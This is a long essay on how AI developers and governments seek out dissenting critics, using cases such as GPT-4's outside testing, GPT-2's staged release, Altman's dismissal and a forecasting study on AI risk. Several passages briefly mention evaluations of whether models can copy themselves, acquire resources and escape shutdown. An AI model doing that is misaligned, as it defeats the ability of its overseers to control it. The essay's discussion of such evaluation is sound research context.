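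In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and compared two ways of staging dissent. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a rival based on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. The value of assigned critics may therefore depend on their instructions, though the comparison doesn't show how a sincere opponent would have done. In *Minority dissent and team innovation* (2001), a study of working teams, dissent was associated with more innovation only where members took a large part in decisions.

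Another danger is crediting disagreement with the benefits of knowledge. In some experiments on groups whose members held different information, researchers gave the dissenter all of it. The dissenter helped the group, but perhaps only because they knew more than anyone else.

These findings apply only partly to expert decisions. The compensation case needed no specialist knowledge, and the answer had no real consequences. The researchers also counted thoughts and rated solutions. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether its judgment of the danger is correct, and having more ideas may not help with that. But keeping the arguments identical probably understates the advantage of real critics, because a sincere opponent outside the laboratory may have spent years developing objections that a devil's advocate has to invent quickly.

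Whether a critic sincerely disagrees should matter least when the critic can demonstrate the problem. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a poison, colleagues can repeat the test, so it makes no difference whether the tester opposes the release. A demonstration can't settle whether a remaining risk is acceptable, so the case for finding someone who really disagrees is much stronger in those disputes.

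### The outside testers of GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to test its language model GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model, reports that more than 50 experts took part, from fields including fairness, alignment, disinformation, chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose areas where earlier models had caused concern or where users were increasingly interested in using the technology, then looked for people with research or work experience in them.

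The company acknowledged that its method favoured people with higher education or industry experience, and that participants typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. It thought this had probably influenced how participants interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its approach had probably favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

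The system card shows where such a bias might do damage. OpenAI designed and tested most of its safeguards in English and from a US-centric point of view, and it warned that they might wrongly classify text as hateful in other cultural settings. Testers with the same background as the designers were poorly placed to notice this, so their errors correlated with OpenAI's.

The selection covered a broader range of worries, including both alignment researchers and specialists in fairness, who study harms that AI already causes. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, also ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The selection left out people whose task was to argue that OpenAI should not release the model at all, and members of the public without professional credentials who would have to live with it.

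OpenAI had recruited the testers to find faults in the model. Some of them may have opposed the release, but their findings do not show what they thought of it. OpenAI thanked 41 of them by name and said that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAIs policies". This disclaimer protects the testers' reputations and means that the list cannot be cited as evidence that 41 experts considered the release wise.

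OpenAI did consult forecasters with a record of accuracy about how the release might accelerate competition, but its later testing was narrower. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can converse aloud, OpenAI used 65 testers in the fourth phase alone, and asked them to explore the model's capabilities, look for new risks and stress-test its safeguards. More testers will find more faults, but they won't include an opponent of the release unless someone seeks one out.

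### The Bletchley guest list

The British government invited governments, AI companies and researchers to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, the guests also included "a very few selected representatives from civil society".

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations protested in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister. Connected by Data (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, says it coordinated the letter with Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. The signatories objected to a "closed door event" that concentrated on speculative risks while AI was already threatening people "in the here and now". Amnesty International (2023) gave an example of such a threat, arguing that governments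 often present AI systems as technical fixes for social problems when the systems are really a way to cut costs and make punitive policies harsher for marginalised people.

The organisers' stated reason was space. Verdict reported that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had announced a limit of 100 attendees because the venue was small. That limit doesn't explain how the organisers divided the places. The agenda explains it better, because the government had called a meeting about the most advanced, or "frontier", systems, and a company that builds them looks more relevant to that subject than a union whose members might lose their jobs to them.

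The government could reasonably have doubted whether every signatory knew much about frontier models, but not whether any did. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* lists Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and individuals associated with the Alan Turing Institute among the supporters. Many signatories also depended little on the AI companies and had different worries from the organisers, both of which make critics worth hearing.

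The summit therefore gave little room to critics focused on present harms and to the workers and communities most affected. Their subjects still reached the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley, which mentions human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy alongside frontier risks. The letter was less informative about people who want development stopped, because its signatories complained about the guest list and the agenda and wanted more say in how governments regulate AI.

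They also complained late. Clifford had announced the limit earlier in October, and by the time the letter appeared, the organisers could hardly have changed the invitations. If the organisers had circulated a draft agenda in the summer, they could have heard the same objection in time to act on it.

### The panel behind the International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to a recurring scientific review of AI capabilities and risks, which the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs at the British government's request. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had a writing team of more than 30 and an Expert Advisory Panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

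The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out procedures for the first edition, under which governments nominated the panel and the chair appointed the writers and senior advisers. The chair also had the final decision on scope and wording. If panel members disagreed, he and the secretariat would first seek consensus, and he would decide if that failed. Members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

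The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025 during work on the second edition, repeats the offer to note dissenting views. This protection is valuable because readers can see that someone disagreed and judge the reasons. But the procedures give it only to the panel, not to writers or outside reviewers whose objections fail. In the 2026 edition, the only commitment to reviewers is to incorporate their feedback "where appropriate".

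Panel members may also hesitate to dissent. Some hold government posts; Canada's nominee, Mona Nemer, is the country's chief science adviser. The UK government also expects members to share and promote the findings in their own countries, which would be awkward for anyone who had dissented from them.

Sceptics of catastrophic risk contributed to the 2026 edition. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for challenging such fears. His frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers.

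Critics who focus on present harms were in a weaker position. About 30 civil-society bodies, including the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed the draft. No trade union reviewed it, nor did any of the three organisations that had coordinated the Bletchley letter. The 2025 edition had covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, but the new one was narrower and concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier. Bengio said that he and his colleagues had narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and because other bodies, including a new United Nations panel, could cover the rest.

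That is a sensible division of labour if the other bodies do their part, and the 2026 edition still covers jobs and sexual images made without consent. But the choice of topics can exclude critics even when they remain on the list. A reviewer who cares most about biased software could complain that the subject had been dropped, but had no chapter on it to correct. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had already said that the first edition's process had a narrow scope and a "limited set of stakeholders".

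The review makes no policy recommendations, so people who want AI development stopped could challenge its account of the evidence but could not ask for an assessment of the case for stopping.

### California's working group

California chose its experts after a public dispute over SB 1047, a bill its legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have made companies test AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and limit any risks they found. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it that August in the magazine Fortune (2024), arguing that it was well-intended but would harm American innovation. Nine days later, Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine that it would protect both consumers and innovation. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, also defended the bill in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024).

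Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September and asked Li to help lead a group to advise on what to do instead. Fortune (2024) noted that she had vocally opposed the bill and that her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Her co-leads were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The Governor of California (2025) justified the choice by their expertise, saying he had convened leading experts to develop "workable guardrails" based on empirical evidence.

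Li had criticized the bill, which put her on the side of the governor who vetoed it. The people who doubted his decision had supported the bill, and they joined the process later and with less power. Bengio and Lessig were among 24 named reviewers of the draft. They could object to what the group had written, but Li and her co-leads decided what to change.

*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) announced that the co-leads of the group, which studied AI frontier models, would write a draft with academics and other experts, then share it widely and invite comments. Drafting first gives critics a specific text to criticize, but it also lets the co-leads choose the questions before critics comment.

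*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) received more than 60 responses to its draft. Universities, businesses and civil-society groups each supplied at least a quarter of them, so at most a quarter came from anyone else. Ten of the 24 named reviewers had posts at Berkeley, where Chayes is a dean.

The final version left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres, because the group understood the governor to be asking mainly about frontier models. Workers who feared for their jobs could fill in the public form, but the group would leave the subject for further inquiry. Ordinary Californians appeared mainly as survey data. In a 2023 poll of 1,500 Californians, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI, and 38% were optimistic or excited. The group also offered little to advocates of a halt, because it set out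 to balance benefits and risks and assumed that development would continue.

Even so, the result did more than expand on Li's magazine article. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of some serious risks had grown since the veto. They favoured requiring companies to publish information about their systems, and supported outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, but took no position on any particular bill. Someone who opposes one law may accept much of what its supporters want, so public opposition to a law is an unreliable guide to whether a person will provide the missing dissent.

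### The same names on several lists

These lists overlap a good deal. Seven of California's 24 reviewers also contributed to the 2026 international review. Bengio chaired it, Narayanan advised, Jessica Newman helped write it, and Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage, David Evan Harris and Helen Toner commented informally. California's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, were also in the international review's writing group. Two GPT-4 testers contributed to the international review too, Sam Manning as a member of the writing group and Dan Hendrycks as an informal reviewer.

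Some overlap is unavoidable, because few people know the subject well and have time for such work. These people also disagree on important matters. But the more often organisers call on them, the more the organisers' evidence comes from the same source. Bommasani and colleagues took their account of AI's capabilities and risks directly from the first international review, which Bengio had chaired. When he reviewed their draft, he could tell them whether they had understood that account, but he could not independently check whether it was right. Organisers could reduce the problem with little effort by comparing their list with those of earlier bodies and keeping a few places for qualified people who appear on none of the earlier lists.

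## Asking before a consequential move

Under the norm from 80,000 Hours, a group should drop a project if a significant minority of informed people expects it to do significant harm, but it should first try to agree with those people about the project's value. Without this step, which is easy to skip, the group is only counting how many people object.

### When to ask

Nobody can consult others about every decision. 80,000 Hours recommends matching the amount of vetting to the stakes, so a student running a few university events needs very little and someone lobbying for a major change in government policy needs a lot. It worries most about what it calls fragile fields, which have no settled reputation, give little feedback on success, lack an expert consensus, or involve opponents who could use one group's mistake against the whole field. It thinks AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest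 area it recommends, while global health is relatively safe.

Steps that are hard to reverse also call for more advice. A media campaign creates lasting first impressions, and an organisation that has hired quickly can shrink only by firing people. Dalton and Vollmer add that it can matter who does something first. The first person to speak publicly about an idea shapes how others discuss it, and the idea may become associated with that person's reputation. But if a careful group spends six months consulting, a careless one may go first.

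Another warning sign is an obvious opportunity that nobody has taken. People with more experience may have tried it and failed, or may be avoiding it because of a flaw that a newcomer can't see. Asking them is the easiest way to find out.

80,000 Hours accepts that in an emergency like COVID-19, some people who could help could not first spend a year training, and it doesn't think that everyone without prior expertise should have stood aside. But even in an emergency, there is usually time to spend an hour on the phone with critics.

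### How to ask

The guidance doesn't set a number of critics. The right number depends on how likely each critic is to spot a flaw and how likely each is to leak the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has a serious flaw and that each critic has a made-up 30% chance of spotting it and 2% chance of leaking the plan. With five critics, the chance that at least one spots the flaw is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, and the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. Doubling to ten critics raises the chance of spotting the flaw by 14 percentage points, to 97%, and the chance of a leak by almost 9, to 18%.

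That calculation assumes the critics are independent. If their errors are correlated, each extra critic is less likely to catch something the others missed but just as likely to leak. Groups that fear leaks therefore have reason to ask fewer and more varied people, but in practice the fear probably leads them to ask friends they trust.

Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, planning to release the model's weights (its trained numbers) afterwards. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

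How much critics see can depend on how much they need. A campaigner can circulate the whole draft, but a researcher with a dangerous result might first describe only the kind of result it is. If a critic's objection settles the matter, the researcher doesn't have to reveal the details. If it doesn't, the researcher can share a summary, and then perhaps the full result under an agreement.

OpenAI used a version of this for GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company gave outside research partners either the model, under a legal agreement, or a secure interface for sampling its text. The agreement barred partners from passing the model on or using it commercially. Partners also had to submit manuscripts for safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission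 only on safety grounds. These terms limit leaks but also make critics less free, since a partner who concluded that OpenAI was being reckless would have needed its approval to publish the finding.

Asking critics "What do you think of our plan?" invites politeness. A group will learn more by asking what harm the plan would do that would not happen otherwise, how likely that harm is, and what the critic would do instead. It should also ask who else could take the same step and how soon. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories would soon build and publish something similar, which is why Solaiman and colleagues recommended better communication channels between organisations.

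There is no standard waiting time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. A more useful rule comes from computer security. In *Why I attack*, Carlini argues that someone who finds a flaw should favour giving the owners time if they can repair it, and going public at once if they can't, because telling a few people who can do nothing achieves little. The rule doesn't transfer exactly, because groups consult critics for their judgement as well as for repairs. Still, a group that extends its deadline should be able to name somebody who is using the extra time.

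Before replies arrive, the group should also decide what it will do if people object. "A significant minority" could mean two critics out of ten, or four out of ten, and a group that hasn't set the number in advance will be tempted to pick whichever one lets it proceed. A group that wants to keep the final decision can promise something weaker, such as a written answer to each objection, a fixed delay, or a smaller version of the move that it could still withdraw.

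### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought withholding the larger versions was a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

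Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold the largest version of GPT-2, so he set out to copy it. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800, and Google supplied the heavy computing for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he announced that he would release the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". In a much longer essay dated 6 June, he gave his reasons and asked readers to argue with them.

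That gave critics 25 days to change his mind, and they did so within seven. On 13 June, Leahy (2019) announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model.

Leahy had talked for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI. They told him that the company had debated the decision more than its announcement suggested, and Clark explained some of the possible dangers and how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy was grateful but unconvinced. The argument that persuaded him came from a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. It was that someone will eventually build something truly dangerous, and researchers need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then.

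Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself. Many of the people who replied to him, perhaps most, favoured release, so he would have gone ahead if he had followed a simple vote. But his critics convinced him that he had given too little weight to the precedent he would set.

In these conversations, OpenAI also helped Leahy discover that his copy was far weaker than the original. *Addendum* reports results on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had let training data mix with test data, and he admitted that he had got cold feet and acted rashly once he realised what he might have. He still held the model back, partly because someone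 could have used it as a shortcut to a stronger one and partly because releasing it would have undercut his message. Consultation therefore prevented very little direct harm in this case, and the evidence that it worked concerns only one person's reasoning.

Some readers disliked Leahy's public ultimatum and thought he should have written to OpenAI first. That would have been more courteous, but it would probably have failed, because his conversation with OpenAI didn't persuade him. Shlegeris, for his part, later confirmed that he wouldn't have contacted Leahy without the public announcement. A student with no contacts can't assemble a panel of critics, but a public announcement may reach critics he has never heard of.

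A public call for objections also reaches people who aren't critics, including some who may want to misuse the system. OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing how to abuse GPT-2, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to media coverage of the launch. Those people showed little technical skill, and their interest had faded by mid-May. With a more dangerous system, a public call could attract people capable of misusing it, so consulting a few advisers privately would be better.

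Others besides Leahy could have released a copy of GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, though nobody had yet published a full-size version. OpenAI found these conversations difficult because they required talking candidly about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. Even persuasive critics face the unilateralist's curse. If they had an 80% chance of winning over each of six groups, they would win over all six only 26% of the time.

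Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released their own copy of OpenAI's GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that the two had no previous experience of language modelling. Delaying the release could work only if the model was hard to copy, and they had shown that it wasn't. They added that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed access to one.

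Gokaslan and Cohen had also tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers, without success. A reply might not have stopped them. They wanted to clarify technical details, and because they believed almost anyone could release the same thing, they had little reason to think their own restraint mattered. Leahy's argument about precedent was the best available answer to that belief, but OpenAI missed an opportunity to present it to them. OpenAI later thanked Gokaslan, Cohen and Leahy for comments on drafts of its report.

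OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model. That model was already public, so the extra risk seemed small. Other groups had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, mainly to provide an example of a complete staged release.

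During the nine months, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output, a rate it considered too low to rely on the detector alone. But talking to critics could not keep the model out of circulation, because every group able to build one like it would have had to agree. It also did not restrain Leahy for long. About two years later, he said on The Jim Rutt Show that he belonged to a project trying to build a model like GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and release it openly.

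### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who did not work there.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the directors had told almost no one except their lawyers about the plan to remove Altman, because they were sure he would do everything he could to undermine the board if he suspected anything. Mira Murati, whom they appointed as interim chief executive, found out the night before. Microsoft, the company's main investor, heard just before the public did. Toner also said that senior executives had brought the directors complaints and documents about Altman. So the directors had consulted insiders about his conduct, but hardly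 anyone about what would happen if they removed him.

Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned in less than a week, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

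The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors acted within their discretion, but they moved quickly, did not warn important stakeholders or give Altman a chance to respond, and did not foresee that they would destabilise the company.

A critic could have predicted the staff's reaction. Employees were waiting for a share sale that would value the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft had the money and the computers to hire the whole workforce. Someone who had been through the dismissal of a popular founder might also have warned the directors that a vague public explanation would not satisfy people for even a weekend.

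The directors had a reason for secrecy, though, because the people best placed to argue for keeping Altman were also the most likely to tell him. A confidential adviser from outside the company, such as a retired chief executive, would have been safer to consult, and the directors could have described the situation without naming anyone. The adviser could not have gauged the mood of OpenAI's staff, but could have asked whether the directors had tried to. Lawyers are a poor substitute if they are asked only to make sure the dismissal is valid.

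Better advice might have led the directors to prepare a fuller statement, speak to Microsoft earlier, or leave Altman in place, but they could not have learned from it whether he deserved to be removed. If Altman had heard about the plan, he might have blocked it. His supporters would have seen that as a disaster averted, and the directors would have seen it as proof that keeping quiet was right. 80,000 Hours recommends that the head of a large project have a board to check the most important decisions. OpenAI had a board, but almost nobody was checking the board's own decisions in those weeks.

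### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The policy required particular protections once a model reached a certain level of capability, and Anthropic pledged to delay development or release if they weren't in place. The third version, announced on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to delay (Anthropic, 2026).

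The company's main argument was about competitors. In a passage PC Gamer quotes from the new policy, it warned that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while rivals were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause.

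Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, and asked how far this broke its promises. He noted that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made those commitments. Other critics complained that the company was blaming competition while its leaders publicly argued against a pause.

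All of these objections came after publication. Anthropic says the new version reflects what it learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. TIME reported that Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had reviewed an early draft with the company's permission. But the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic sought out people who opposed dropping the pledge, or whether any outsider's objection changed the text.

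An opponent could have tested both arguments. If the problem was Anthropic's incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, one remedy was to let someone else declare it, such as evaluators embedded in the company. The argument about competitors depends on what they would do, including whether they would treat Anthropic's retreat as permission to relax their own rules. People at other companies and in government may know more about that than Anthropic does. Critics could also have spoken for people who had relied on the pledge when they joined the company or defended it in public.

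Asking would have had fairly small downsides. A draft policy contains no instructions for building a weapon, so a leak would have been more embarrassing than dangerous. Opponents would have had time to organise, but many of them were the people to whom Anthropic had made the promise. Delay could have been a problem if a new model was about to cross a threshold and force a pause under the old rules, though that is a reason to start consulting sooner. California's working group had already shown that publishing a draft for comment was practical.

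Anthropic can still amend the policy, and its policy page shows an update dated 26 May 2026. But people would trust a restored pledge less than they trusted the original, since they now know the company will withdraw it under competitive pressure. If Anthropic had published a draft a month before the change, it would have heard much the same complaints while the pledge was still in force.

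## Adversarial collaboration between opposing camps

When critics comment on a draft, the people who wrote it also judge the comments. Adversarial collaboration reduces that control by having opponents agree in advance on how to test their dispute and then run the test together, which makes it harder for either side to dismiss the result.

### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method as an alternative to trading hostile replies in journals. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) is an early example. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown that people often think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Ralph Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked how many women out of a group fitted each description and worded the "and" less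 ambiguously. He and Kahneman agreed on experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Asking about numbers was not enough to remove the error, but it disappeared with Hertwig's wording once the experimenters took out some unrelated filler items. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the findings differently.

The method has four steps:

1. Each side states the other's view until the other accepts the statement as fair.
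2. Both sides choose a test on which they expect different results.
3. Before seeing the results, they write down what each possible result would mean for their dispute.
4. An arbiter whom both trust oversees the work and settles quarrels about procedure.

The third step is the easiest to skip and probably the most valuable, because people can explain away almost any result once they know it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues likewise stress in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the parties should agree beforehand which data would move each of them towards the other's position.

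In *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues used the method to study whose political beliefs respond least to evidence. Some psychologists think conservatives are the most rigid, others think extremists of every kind are, and others think left and right are equally rigid. The collaborators fixed their predictions and analyses in advance and tested 6,181 people in two studies. Conservatism and extremism were both associated with slightly more rigidity, but the effects were tiny and not entirely consistent. The results didn't vindicate any camp, and they give researchers good reason to avoid strong claims about the subject.

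### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how people predict events. Its 2022 forecasting tournament left AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate tournament forecasts, far apart on how likely AI is to destroy humanity by 2100. In April and May 2023, the institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks to find out why the two groups disagreed. Nobody can settle the dispute by experiment, so the institute looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a party's mind about it. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

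The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The researchers expected each to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, but one put it at 4%.

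Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the study and helped shape it. Its staff suggested the first concerned participants and recommended or approved the experts in that group. They also recommended reading for the sceptics, including a series of essays by the organisation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Most of the sceptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk, one of them from Open Philanthropy. A catastrophe would count as caused by AI only if more than 80% of a panel of the funder's researchers believed that it would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022.

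None of this seems to have produced a result that suited the funder, since the sceptics remained sceptical. But only the sceptics were given extra reading and seminars on the case for concern, and they could fairly have complained that the other camp chose the material. The design was therefore a more thorough test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether the concerned camp would.

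Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other camp. They had to summarise each other's views and then propose cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Moderators from the research team ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussions became combative. The participants and researchers came up with roughly 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts that took about ten minutes each, and asked for hour-long forecasts on four questions.

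### What eight weeks changed

Rosenberg and colleagues asked a concerned group and a sceptical group to estimate the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

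Even that modest convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and one person's forecast fell from 60% to 30% partly because a pause or slowdown in research now looked more likely. Among the sceptics, five forecasts rose, four fell and one changed because of a typing error. Their mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

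A conversation can help people refine their forecasts even if they still disagree afterwards. One sceptic, for example, had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.000001%. During a call, they guessed there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that if they expected to raise the forecast later, it was probably too low already. They raised it to 0.0001%, a hundred times higher but still far below the concerned group's forecasts.

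The researchers tested four explanations for the disagreement:

- The two groups had not engaged properly or did not understand each other.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
- They had different worldviews, going well beyond AI.

The evidence counts against the first explanation. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each camp's account of its opponents' arguments broadly matched what the opponents had written. For example, concerned participants reported that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and sceptics reported that alignment was a difficult technical problem.

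However, the researchers themselves judged that the summaries matched. They never directly asked participants whether the other side had understood them, although the method's first step requires this. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the case for concern left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems more accurate.

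### How to measure a crux

The cruxes people name are often events that would astonish them. But if they are nearly certain such an event won't happen, waiting to see will probably teach them nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore multiplied the size of each possible change of mind by its probability.

The researchers asked each person for three probabilities about the ultimate question U (will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?) and a possible crux C: P(U), P(C), and P(U|C), the chance of catastrophe if C happens. These determine P(U|¬C), the chance of catastrophe if C doesn't happen, because P(U) is the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chances of C and not-C.

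To measure the distance between an old forecast q and a new forecast p, the study uses a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the improvement in score that someone who now believes p expects from having dropped q, if the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The value of information (VOI) is the average distance a person expects to move when they learn whether C happened:

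VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(¬C) × D(P(U|¬C), P(U))

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. The forecaster would raise the risk to 28% if this happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. With logarithms to base 10, the question's VOI is about 0.0045. A perfect crux, which would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, would score about 0.217. The question therefore scores about 2% of the maximum, which is similar to the scores of the concerned group's best questions.

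The logarithm makes a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would on an ordinary scale. But someone who starts at 0.1% is almost sure of the answer and has little left to learn, so their maximum score is about 0.0034, compared with 0.24 for someone who starts at 25%. The researchers therefore also reported each score as a percentage of its maximum.

The value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to two people. Their disagreement is the distance from the first forecast to the second plus the distance back again:

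G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer:

VOD = G(now) − [P*(C) × G(if C) + (1 − P*(C)) × G(if not C)]

Here P*(C) is a compromise between their two estimates of how likely C is. The researchers turned each estimate into odds, multiplied the two together and took the square root. The answer should bring the pair closer together if the VOD is positive and move them further apart if it is negative.

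In the study's example, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, is coming, and Bob gives it 1%. Alice puts the chance of doom at 60% and Bob at 1%, so their disagreement is 1.28. If AGI arrives, both will say 60% and the disagreement will vanish. If it doesn't, Alice will still say 60% while Bob drops to 0.4%, and the disagreement will grow to about 1.53. Their compromise probability of AGI is 50%, so the expected disagreement is about 0.76. The VOD is the expected reduction, roughly 0.52, so resolving this crux should remove about 40% of their disagreement.

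### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

None of the real questions came close to 40%. The best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and escape being switched off outside the laboratory. The researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. For 49 of them, one of the two versions of this question was the crux expected to remove the most disagreement. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

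The pair in the middle of the ranking had the aliases Blake and Yael.

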